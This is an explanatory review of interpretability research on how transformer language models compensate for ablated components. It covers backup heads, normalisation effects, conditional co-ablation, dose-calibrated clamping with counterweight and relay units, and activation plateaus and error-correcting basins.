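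Normalisation can restore more of the correct token's logit than of its lead over a rival token. If the rival's logit is five times the second entry divided by the length, it rises from 3 to 4 when the head is removed, although the head contributed nothing to it. The correct token's lead falls from 5 to 2, whereas without the rescaling it would have fallen to 1.5. Normalisation has therefore restored 1.5 of the correct token's logit but only 0.5 of its lead. Because it multiplies all the logits by the same factor, it can never change which token comes first.

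The factor in real models is much closer to 1. Rushing and Nanda calculate that a factor of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a 10-logit gap, which is a sizeable part of a typical head's effect. They suggest that the residual stream shortens because a useful head tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the network, while the output that replaces it does not.

They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. This number is rough because the percentage was enormous or negative on some tokens, so they counted anything above 100% as 100% and anything below zero as zero. They ask readers to treat the result as a sign that the mechanism exists, and it played a smaller role in later experiments. On a true-or-false task in four newer models, Ahmad and colleagues found that renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they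 checked. When the *Conditional Co-Ablation* experiments froze the scaling factors in GPT-2 small, removing the name movers still made the backup heads more important, by about 81% as much as it did without the freezing. These two studies measured different things, so they don't provide a single percentage to replace the 30%, but in both of them most of the compensation came from components that changed their behaviour rather than from normalisation.

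Rushing and Nanda also examined more closely the MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues had found to work against the top prediction. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. When the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It works the same way as the relaxation of a copy-suppression head.

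A few neurons account for much of this compensation on any one token. On more than 40% of the tokens examined, the single most helpful neuron in Llama-7B's last layer, out of 11,008, made up for at least 10% of one removed head's direct effect. The neurons that help vary with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in directions that largely cancelled out.

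In their work on ordinary text, Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup heads sometimes move names in an intact model, so "backup" describes their role only on one kind of sentence. When they fed the residual stream that the name movers normally receive directly to the backups, the backups began to move names.

Self-repair fits the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer refines a draft of the prediction carried in the residual stream. Under this hypothesis, when several heads can do the same job, the earliest one does it and leaves a signal in the stream that the job is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead. As further evidence, one head in GPT-2 medium contributes less when its own output is added to its input. However, informal observations suggest that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token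 do not seem to have replacements, so the hypothesis may hold for some jobs and not others.

### Searching for backups with conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads because they happened to remove all the name movers together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* turns that accident into a search. The researcher supplies a primary set, such as the three name movers, and the method scores every other head by how much more it matters once the primary set is gone:

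score = effect of removing the head after the primary set − effect of removing it from the intact model

The effect is how much the model's predictions change overall, so the method doesn't require specifying a correct answer. For each prompt, the method computes the variance of the changes in all the tokens' logits, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. It then averages these variances over the prompts. If removing a head raises every logit by 1, the probabilities stay the same and the effect is zero. If it lowers only one token's logit by 1, and that token had a probability of 0.5, the effect is 0.25.

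Subtracting the intact effect distinguishes backup heads from heads that are always important. A head that is always important has a large effect both before and after the removal, so its score is near zero. A backup head has a small effect before the removal and a larger one after it, so its score is positive. On GPT-2 small, the procedure scores 141 heads. This requires 283 runs over the prompts plus a shared run of the intact model, which takes seconds on one graphics processor.

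The argument for removing the primary set at all rests on a tiny model:

output = q + (1 − q) × b

Suppose a network's output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 when the primary path works and 0 when it does not, and b is the activity of a backup unit, normally 1. Another unit, n, also has activity 1 but no connection to the output. While q is 1, the factor (1 − q) is zero, so removing b or changing it slightly has no effect on the output, and the same is true of n. Because the two units have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect, no score computed from those three measurements can distinguish the backup from the useless unit. If q is set to 0, the output is still 1, but removing b then reduces it to 0, while removing n leaves it at 1.

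This proof covers measurements of one unit at a time. It doesn't rule out finding a dormant backup by reading the network's weights or by noticing which units are active together. Real backups also aren't fully dormant, since they contribute 0.57 when the network is intact.

The researchers tested the method on Wang and colleagues' eight backup heads. They scored it by ROC-AUC, the probability that a ranking places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

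| Ranking of heads by | Name movers removed? | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head | No | 0.603 |
| AtP*, a gradient-based estimate of that effect | No | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head | Yes | 0.758 |
| Growth in AtP* | Both conditions | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both conditions | 0.941 |
| Activity that rises and falls with the name movers' | No | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | No | 0.96 |

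Comparing the two conditions clearly works better than measuring importance in either one, and it works about as well with gradients as with full ablations. But the measures in the last two rows do just as well using only the intact model. Knowing which heads are active together with the name movers, or which attend to the right name, is enough to find most of the backups here. The attention measure requires knowing what a name mover does, so it wouldn't help with an unfamiliar circuit. Measuring shared activity requires only the primary set, which conditional co-ablation also requires.

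Despite the high ROC-AUC, only four of the eight highest-scoring heads are known backups, and only six of the top twenty are. Some of the others may be real backups that the original threshold left out. To check, the researchers made a second answer key without removing any components, by looking for heads that attend to the right name and have weights suited to copying it, but contribute little in the intact model. They found five such heads, three of them from the original eight, and the method scored 0.983 against this key.

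The backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, and general disruption doesn't reproduce the pattern. To test this, the researchers tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in harm to the task, overall change in the predictions and depth in the network. When they used these sets as the primary set, the ROC-AUC on new prompts averaged 0.40 (standard deviation 0.13), against about 0.94 for the name movers.

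Other tests of the heads that conditional co-ablation selects are less decisive. With the name movers removed, freezing its top eight heads at their intact values reduced the margin by 0.90, but freezing the eight that AtP* chose reduced it by 1.36, although none of those is a known backup. The researchers also removed the name movers together with each method's top eight heads and compared the resulting margins with those after removing the known backups. The average difference was 0.99 for conditional co-ablation and 1.24 for random heads, a modest advantage for conditional co-ablation.

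GPT-2 small is the only model for which the heads the method should select are already known, so the researchers tested it on induction heads in eight other models, with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters. In each model they removed the four strongest induction heads, then ten more that the method selected, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting a repeated sequence. The damage was between 1.9 and 22 times as great as when the ten heads were chosen at random. This is weak evidence that the selected heads had been dormant, because removing any head that helps with repetition would do more damage than removing a random one.

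Conditional co-ablation did more damage in five of the eight models than a stronger baseline, which selects the next ten induction heads. AtP*, which uses only the intact model, did slightly better than conditional co-ablation on average across the model families, causing 6.86 times the damage of random heads compared with 6.70.

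## Whether compensation is a response to damage

A component that contributes more after an ablation may have been idle until something upstream failed, as the term "backup head" suggests. Or it may have been offsetting the removed component all along, and now has less to offset. Head 10.7 fits this second account because it suppresses whatever word the model already predicts.

Suppose an experimenter turns one component down in steps and records how much a later unit adds to the correct answer's logit. Three invented units might respond like this:

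| Signal left in the first component | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit with a threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Straight line starting at zero | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Straight line starting below zero | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

A standard ablation gives only the values in the first and last columns. The threshold unit and the line that starts at zero have the same values in both, so a single deletion can't distinguish them. The line that starts below zero has a different value in the intact model, but it also rises by 2. The usual self-repair formula counts only changes, so it gives all three units the same score.

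In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues published measurements of the middle columns. They concluded that the apparent reaction to damage is a fixed relationship between two components, already present in the intact model.

### Every clamp is a dose

The experiments use pairs of statements that differ in one detail, which makes one true and the other false. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on "The capital of France is Paris" and 2 on "The capital of France is Rome". The midpoint, m, is 4. The contrast, Δ, is the value on the partner statement minus the value on the original, or 2 − 6 = −4. If an experimenter clamps the neuron to a value v while the model reads the true statement, the dose is

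λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

| Clamped value | Dose | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | The neuron's normal value |
| 5 | +½ | Half of its signal about truth remains |
| 4 | 0 | No signal either way |
| 2 | −1 | The value for the false statement |
| 0 | −2 | Further towards "false" than the false statement itself |

Setting this neuron to zero therefore doesn't just remove its signal. It reverses the signal and doubles it.

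Less obviously, mean ablation can strengthen the signal that the experimenter wanted to remove. If the neuron averages 4.5 over the whole dataset, clamping it to 4.5 gives this pair a dose of +0.25, which is close to neutral. On another pair, where the neuron's values are 4.2 and 3.8, the same clamp gives a dose of +2.5 and strengthens the signal. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1.

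When resample ablation draws its replacement from the same task, its effect is close to random. A replacement from another true statement leaves the neuron's activation roughly unchanged, while one from a false statement reverses it. Some of the erratic self-repair that Rushing and Nanda found on ordinary text could therefore come from uncontrolled doses, although nobody has yet recalculated their results on the dose scale.

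### The nested clamp

The experimenter next measures a later unit while holding the first neuron, the core, at a chosen dose. At a dose of +½, the experimenter clamps the core to 5 on the true statement and to 3 on the false one, values equally far from the midpoint on opposite sides. The experimenter records the later unit's activation on the false statement, then reruns the true statement with the core still at 5 and overwrites the later unit with the recorded activation.

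The outcome is the model's margin for the right verdict, which on a true statement is the average logit of words such as "True" minus the average logit of words such as "False". The later unit's contribution, E, is how much the margin falls when the experimenter overwrites the unit. The core has the same value in both runs on the true statement, so its own effect cancels out. The unit pushes the model toward the right verdict if E is positive and away from it if E is negative.

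Ahmad and colleagues propose that E follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is the unit's contribution at a dose of zero, when the core carries no information about the verdict. The slope γ is the strength and direction of the coupling between unit and core. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on part of the core's signal and so contributes less as that signal weakens.

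One neuron in Mistral-7B, which raises the logit of "false", has own = −0.393 and γ = −0.398. The line predicts that this neuron lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model and has almost no effect when the core takes its opposite value. Its measured contributions averaged −0.76 and +0.04, respectively. A relay in the same model has own = 0.070 and γ = 0.042, so its predicted contribution falls from 0.11 to 0.03.

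A unit can have a negative slope without opposing the right answer. Another Mistral neuron has own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093, so its predicted contribution is 0.002 in the intact model and 0.188 after a full swap of the core. A researcher who looked only at the intact model would call this neuron dormant, but it fits the same kind of line as the others. "Counterweight" therefore covers both units that stop hindering the right answer and units that start helping it.

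### What the experiments found

Ahmad and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They kept only the pairs in which a model judged both statements correctly, leaving 478 to 598 pairs per model. The core in each model was one or two neurons, and setting them to the values they had for the opposite statement removed 53 to 57% of the margin.

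The researchers used the weights to choose the later units before running any doses. They looked for units whose output raises or lowers the logits of words such as "true", "lie", "wrong" and "illusion", in any language. Most were MLP neurons, and the rest were fixed output directions within heads or MLP layers. The core could reach 81 of them.

Each line was fitted to the doses +1, 0 and −1. Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Seven had slopes near zero, and the other six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff.

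The researchers then measured the units at doses of +½ and −½, which they had not used to fit the lines. The lines' R² at these doses ranged from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. These results required separate "own" values for true and false statements; with a single value for both, R² in Mistral was −0.41.

The weights also partly indicate which units will respond. For each unit, the researchers compared the vector the core writes with the vectors the unit uses to read the residual stream. Units with closer alignment tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. However, alignment doesn't show whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates about as strongly with the unit's effect in the intact model as with the slope.

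To test components that other researchers had chosen, they used the names task in GPT-2 small. They swapped the two names in each sentence and used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, about seven times as steep as the next.

Of the three other heads, 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded. The response of the third, 11.10, fell and then rose as the dose changed. This head was reading the core largely through 10.7, and when the researchers clamped 10.7 as well, the response of 11.10 became nearly linear.

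The GPT-2 result is somewhat fragile. Without the measurements at the normal dose, two of the reachable heads no longer passed the test, and a head that the core can't reach began to pass.

### Why normalisation mattered less here

Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling by the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation, against the earlier estimate of about 30%, but the two percentages have different denominators. The 4.5% is a share of the change in one later neuron, while the 30% is a share of what the removed head had supplied. Ahmad and colleagues checked only one such neuron in each of three models.

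The interventions also affected the residual stream differently. Deleting a component's output usually reduces the stream's norm, whereas swapping in a large enough replacement increases it. On true statements in Qwen, the largest dose increased the norm so much that normalisation shrank the other contributions by about 11%.

Rescaling multiplies by a positive number, so it also can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one. Many of the counterweights did change sign, which means rescaling can't be the main explanation for these units. This doesn't show how much normalisation contributes when researchers delete a component, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend freezing the normalisation factor in such experiments.

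### How much a straight line proves

The lines fit well, but the new doses lay between those used for fitting, so any smooth curve would have done reasonably well. Joining the neighbouring measured points gave about a quarter of the lines' squared error, after scaling for measurement noise, so the true responses bend slightly.

The nested clamp can also make a threshold response look linear, because it compares two runs with the core on opposite sides of the midpoint. Suppose the core takes values of 6 and 2, as in the Paris example, and a later unit stays at zero until the core falls below 4, then adds the shortfall to the logit of "True".

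| Dose | Core on true statement | Unit on true statement | Unit on false statement | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 6 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| +½ | 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −½ | 3 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The unit's activation on the true statement has an obvious threshold, but E is perfectly straight. If the unit switched on at 5, the line's error at the half doses would be about 8% of the unit's range, compared with a median error of 9% in the real data. If it switched on only at 3, the error would be 25%. The experiment is therefore good evidence against units that switch on only after most of the core's signal has gone, but much weaker evidence against units that switch on earlier.

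The unit responds to a low value of the core, which ordinary text also produces, so even an early threshold would not make it a damage detector. The unit in the table is active whenever the model reads the false statement, even with nothing removed. The finding that these units respond to the core in normal use is therefore better supported than the finding that they respond linearly.

The line also fails outside the natural range of doses. For the Mistral counterweight with a slope of −0.398, the line predicts a contribution of 0.80 at a dose of −3 and 2.39 at −7. The measured values were about 1.16 and 1.59, so the response at first rose faster than the line and then levelled off. Ordinary ablations often push the dose outside the natural range. Mean ablation of head 9.6 in GPT-2 small did so for 40% of the prompt pairs, and for those pairs the straight-line law cannot explain the self-repair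 that earlier researchers saw.

The choice of units also limits the result. Qwen has 6,310 units that visibly promote or suppress words about truth, and only 16 entered the fits. Units with no recognisable vocabulary could not be selected. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is therefore weak evidence about networks in general, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. They studied one kind of judgement, at one token, and don't know whether the result extends to longer generated text.

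The names task may also have been easy to fit with a straight line. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the rankings of GPT-2 small's heads by noising and denoising, which should agree if later layers respond linearly. The correlation was 0.919 when they swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when they used unrelated names. Ahmad and colleagues used swapped names, which keep the two runs close together and leave little room for nonlinear behaviour.

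In the same study, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six heads from their clean to their corrupted values. The interaction between each head and the rest of the model grew roughly in proportion to how far the activations had moved. This supports a gradual response, although the measurement covers everything downstream and could average out thresholds in individual units.

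### Whether a counterweight can be a repair

A counterweight meets the definition of compensation, even though it was active before the loss, because its contribution changes in a way that offsets part of that loss. The float valve in Ktesibios's water clock is also always in operation and responds gradually, and it still restores the water level.

Unlike the valve, a counterweight gets no feedback within a forward pass, and nothing compares the output with a target, so the amount of compensation depends on the slopes training happened to produce. The 16 relays are further evidence against a repair system because they make the loss worse.

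How much the counterweights help also varies. With the core fully swapped, Gemma had a margin of 1.55 on true statements, and overwriting its strongest counterweight reduced this to 1.08. That neuron had lowered the margin by 1.42 in the intact model, so it had switched from hindering the right answer to helping it. In Qwen, overwriting the strongest counterweight at the same dose raised the margin from 1.12 to 1.50, so that neuron still hindered the right answer, though less than before.

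Changes of sign like Gemma's depend on the swap. Under the linear law, a clamp that sets the core to the same value for true and false statements can remove a counterweight's opposition to the core but can't reverse it. Most ablation experiments use clamps of this kind, such as zero ablation and mean ablation.

### Rival explanations

The main rival explanation is the dormant backup, a component that does nothing until the primary one fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses this term for the backup name movers, but they already contribute to the answer in the intact model, and their output rises at the first small reduction in the name movers. Both facts fit a gradual response better than a switch. Truly dormant units may still exist elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues say that a unit that has no coupling in the intact model and activates only after an ablation would contradict their account, and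 that their experiments don't rule one out.

The two search methods may be finding partly different components. A counterweight can compensate just by ceasing to oppose, but its effect then shrinks, so conditional co-ablation gives it a negative score. This may be one reason the score only weakly predicts repair. In twelve further tests, *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed a primary set of heads, froze each remaining head at its intact value, and counted the extra loss as that head's repair. The score correlated positively with repair in eleven of the twelve tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

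Another explanation is that each layer routinely revises the output of earlier layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found direct evidence of this in undamaged models. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, which is positive when two vectors point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposing ones. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. For comparison, in Llama 3.1 8B, where the vectors have 4,096 entries, the similarity between two random vectors would rarely be more than 0.03 from zero.

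The opposition was roughly proportional to what the earlier layer had written. It was also learned during training. OLMo 7B, an open model with saved training checkpoints, showed no consistent pattern 5% of the way through training, but one had begun to appear by 21%. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer suppresses the unsuitable ones. If an experimenter removes the candidates, the suppression disappears too, and the result looks like repair.

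This pattern can't explain all compensation. Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2, the model family in which researchers first documented backup heads. It is also mostly confined to neighbouring layers, whereas the Mistral counterweight described above is in layer 31 and its core neurons are in layers 19 and 20. Routine revision between neighbouring layers may be related to longer-range counterweights, but they are not the same mechanism.

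Compensation could also be a by-product of training for ordinary prediction. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose. They became more cautious after finding that normalisation produced some of the effect, and warned that other cases might also be side effects of pushing a model into states it never normally reaches. The counterweights, at least, are not a product of instruction tuning, since Ahmad and colleagues found the main ones in the base versions of all four models. This explanation is about where compensation comes from, so it is compatible with both counterweights and routine revision.

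### Observations that would separate them

The most direct test of dormancy is to record a unit's own activation on a single statement, without the partner comparison, while changing the core's dose in small steps, including doses above +1, the highest that Ahmad and colleagues used. A counterweight should respond whether the core's signal rises or falls, and oppose the core more strongly when that signal is stronger than usual. A dormant backup should stay flat while the signal is near its normal value and rise only when the signal falls far enough.

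To test whether a unit responds to damage as such, an experimenter could compare its response on prompts where the core is naturally weak with its response on closely matched prompts where the core is normally strong but has been clamped to the same weak value. The counterweight and routine-revision explanations both predict similar responses, because the later unit receives a similar signal in each case. A larger response to the clamp would suggest that the network detects the mismatch between the core and the rest of its state.

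Neither test would show why training produced the response. To find out, researchers could train otherwise identical models with and without random removal of components and compare the slopes. If compensation is a safeguard, the slopes should be steeper in the models trained with removal. If it is a by-product, both sets of models should develop similar slopes, at about the stage of training when those slopes begin to improve ordinary predictions.

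## How later layers pull disturbed activations back

Ablation removes a component, and the rest of the network reacts. Experimenters can also disturb a network more mildly by shifting an activation, for example by adding a vector to the residual stream, while leaving every component working. Transformers often produce nearly the same output despite such shifts. Researchers describe this using attractors and basins, two ideas from the study of dynamical systems.

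### A network that restores a pattern

An attractor is a state that a system stays in once it arrives, and that nearby states move towards. Its basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network whose memories are attractors. A tiny version has five units, each with the value +1 or −1, and stores this pattern:

(+1, +1, −1, +1, −1)

The connection between two units is +1 if they agree in the pattern and −1 if they differ. To update, each unit multiplies the values of the other four by their connections to it, adds the results and takes the sign of the total. If the total is zero, the unit keeps its value.

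Suppose someone flips the second unit, giving (+1, −1, −1, +1, −1). The other four units each contribute +1 to the second unit's total, so it switches back to +1. Every other unit gets three contributions that support its current value and one that opposes it, so it doesn't change, and one round of updates restores the pattern.

The network can also correct two wrong units. With three wrong units, it settles on the pattern with every value flipped, which is also an attractor. The table shows how many pairs of units have values that conflict with the connection between them.

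| Units that differ from the pattern | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in conflict | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Final state | Pattern | Pattern | Pattern | Mirror image | Mirror image | Mirror image |

Updating one unit never increases the number of conflicts, so the network moves toward states with fewer of them. It does this without keeping a separate copy of the pattern or calculating how far its state is from it.

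### How far a transformer resembles it

A Hopfield network applies the same rule until its state stops changing. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with different weights and uses each once per token, so its activations have no time to settle. The undisturbed activation also changes at every layer, so a disturbed activation has no fixed point to return to. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction*, a 2026 account of the residual stream's trajectory, describes research that treats the layers as steps in time. On that view, recovery means that the disturbed path moves closer to the undisturbed one.

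The number of remaining layers limits how much the network can recover. If each layer removed 10% of the gap between the two paths, 30 layers would leave 4% of it, but three layers would leave 73%.

The gap can also appear to shrink when nothing corrects it, because the residual stream's length usually grows from layer to layer. If the length grows from 10 to 50 while the gap stays at 5, the gap falls from half of the length to a tenth, and the disturbed and undisturbed streams point in more similar directions.

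Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Detecting the Disturbance*. They added vectors that represent concepts to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, then measured how much of the gap still lay along the added vector at each later layer. That amount decayed roughly exponentially. This is a real reduction along one direction, though some of the disturbance may have moved into others.

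A layer could pull disturbed activations back by opposing what the previous layer writes, since this opposition grows with the previous layer's output. When Patrawala and colleagues removed one layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing output, mostly early in the network.

They also approximated a layer's response to small disturbances with a linear formula. Along certain directions, the layer adds λ times the disturbance:

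disturbance after the layer = (1 + λ) × disturbance before it

The layer erases the disturbance if λ is −1, leaves it unchanged if λ is 0, and increases it by half if λ is 0.5. About 3,000 of the 4,096 values of λ were negative. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the values for the strongest parts of the earlier layer's output clustered around −1 and 0.5. A layer therefore erases disturbances in some directions and amplifies them in others.

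### Activation plateaus

A small change in the output is weak evidence of correction, because the disturbance may have affected something unimportant. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) randomised about four directions closely tied to the prediction, early in the network. This changed the predicted probabilities about as little as halving the activation along thousands of other directions. The paper attributes part of the repair to later layers, but the change may also have been small because four directions are a very small part of the residual stream.

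In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (July 2024), Heimersheim and Mendel rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small towards random directions. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Random vectors had no such plateau around them, so activation plateaus are specific to the regions where real activations lie.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied the transition between two plateaus. In one example, they used the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very". They replaced the activation at the last word, after the first layer, with a mixture of the two prompts' activations. As the share of the second prompt rose, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, jumped, and then stayed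 close to the second's. With more similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed steadily. They concluded that similar prompts share a stable region.

The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper as training progressed. In untrained models, the change was almost steady, so the regions are learned. The regions are also large, since moving between two prompts typically crossed one boundary while hundreds or thousands of the gates that control MLP neurons changed sign. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although later work found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

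A simple formula shows how repeated steps can produce a plateau. Let 0 stand for one prompt's activation and 1 for the other's, and let each layer replace a value x with 3x² − 2x³.

| Starting value | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
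| 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After three layers, the gap between values that started at 0.10 and 0.30 has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.04, while the gap between values that started at 0.45 and 0.55 has grown from 0.10 to about 0.33. No single layer contains a sharp threshold. Values that started near the middle are still far from either end, and more layers would make the jump steeper.

GPT-2 Large behaves in much the same way. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that each successive layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary between them. They then froze parts of the network by fixing each part's output at its average over the path between two prompts. Freezing the MLP outputs eliminated the plateaus, while freezing the attention outputs had little effect. A version of the model without normalisation had nearly identical plateaus, so they don't depend on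 the rescaling that explains some self-repair after ablation.

### Why crowded features need noise removal

One theory of why networks learn plateaus is based on superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Many researchers think language models do this. A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to one another. Any additional feature must partly overlap with others, so an active feature slightly affects the readings of many inactive ones.

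Suppose an active feature gives a reading of 1, and any two features overlap by about 0.05, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively. If 16 features are active, an inactive feature will typically read about 0.05 × √16, or 0.2, in size instead of 0. A layer that computes new features from these readings passes the errors on, and later layers can add to them. If the layer first sets every reading below 0.5 to 0, it removes most of the interference and keeps the active features.

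Such a threshold would also produce plateaus, because small disturbances would leave inactive features below 0.5. The direction of the disturbance would also matter. A push of 0.6 along one feature's direction would cross the threshold, but a push of the same size spread evenly over 100 features at right angles to each other would add only 0.06 to each and would disappear.

Hänni and colleagues argued in 2024 that a network that computes in superposition must suppress interference while preserving features. Plateaus alone don't confirm their theory. One reader of Heimersheim and Mendel's report objected that similar results would follow without superposition if the model works correctly and represents features as directions. Heimersheim agreed that the theory was not the only explanation, but thought some kind of error correction was still needed to explain the results.

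### Testing whether feature directions are special

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested the prediction about direction. They rotated an activation a towards a direction d without changing its length:

rotated activation = cos(angle) × a + sin(angle) × length of a × d

Here d has length 1 and is at right angles to a. Keeping the activation's length constant prevents the output from changing just because the activation has become longer.

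The main experiment rotated activations after an early layer of Gemma-2-9B and measured how far the activation near the end of the network moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation that moves this later activation farther than a chosen threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the smaller of the two directions' largest responses, so that a rotation along either direction alone could reach it.

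No one knows a language model's true features, so the researchers mainly used contrastive directions as candidates. A contrastive direction is the average difference between the activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The researchers compared how far they had to push activations along each of two contrastive directions with how far they had to push along mixtures of the two.

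Let x and y be the pushes along the two directions when a mixture breaks the plateau. Each is a fraction of the push that direction needs by itself. The researchers fitted the exponent p in

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2 and the two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture of them leaves the plateau at the same total distance as either direction alone. If p is higher, the mixture leaves it at a larger distance.

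| p | Extra push an even mixture needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 2.3 | 5% |
| 3 | 12% |
| No upper limit | Up to 41% |

An exponent above 2 therefore means that the network is more sensitive to the pure directions than to their mixtures.

| Directions | Mean p | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Most active sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| Directions found by searching for large downstream effects | 2.21 | 2.16 |
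| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.97 |

The contrastive result also held in five other models, which ranged from 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across different models, layers, thresholds and other settings.

The value 2 matters because of how the researchers model the network's response. They sum over features, and each term is a weight multiplied by the pth power of the push's overlap with that feature. For two features at right angles, each with a weight of 1, setting p to 2 gives 1 for a pure push and ½ + ½ = 1 for an even mixture, so the pure directions don't stand out. Changing the weights to 4 and 1 doesn't make both stand out, because the mixture gives 2.5 and the weaker feature gives only 1. With both weights at 1 and a p of 4, a pure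 push still gives 1 but the mixture gives ¼ + ¼ = ½, so both pure directions stand out.

A sum of squares also can't single out more features than there are dimensions, because it reduces to at most one independent sensitivity per dimension, however many features it includes. An exponent above 2 removes this restriction, so it is necessary for the kind of error correction the theory predicts.

The measured effect is small, since a p of 2.3 means an even mixture needs a perturbation only about 5% larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true p is higher, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. They tested this in a small denoising network whose features they knew. There, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true features and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. In Gemma, rotating the contrastive directions towards random ones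 steadily reduced p from about 2.4 to 2.0.

Heimersheim reported in 2024 that some directions were unusually sensitive, but later suspected that much of the effect came from the general statistics of activations. The randomly paired differences control for this because they share those statistics without sharing a concept. Their p stayed close to 2.

A high exponent doesn't prove that a direction is a feature, because in preliminary searches the researchers found directions with high exponents that didn't otherwise behave like features. They also acknowledge that plateaus may reflect general robustness, or a tendency to return activations to a curved surface where natural activations lie. The exponent is good evidence that the network treats some directions differently, but weaker evidence that it does so to remove interference.

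### Natural activations and the barriers between them

In October 2026, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues mapped more of the space around activations in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They moved an activation in a full circle around the origin, so its length stayed constant. They passed every point on the circle through one or more layers and measured norm growth and speed. Norm growth is the length of the output divided by the length of the input. Speed is how far the output moves for each small step around the circle, so a low speed means that the layers pack neighbouring points more closely together than they do elsewhere.

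In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, the norms of natural activations usually grew slightly as they passed through a layer, while those of synthetic activations often shrank. The two behaved differently even when the synthetic activations had the same mean and covariance as natural ones. At the best layer in each model, norm growth alone ranked a natural activation above a synthetic one 96.5% to 99.7% of the time, but this test was close to guessing at the last measured layers of Llama and Qwen.

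As synthetic activations passed through the network, their norm growth also gradually approached the normal rate. This is some of the best evidence that later layers pull unusual activations towards familiar regions. It doesn't show that a disturbed activation returns to its original path, because a synthetic activation has no original path.

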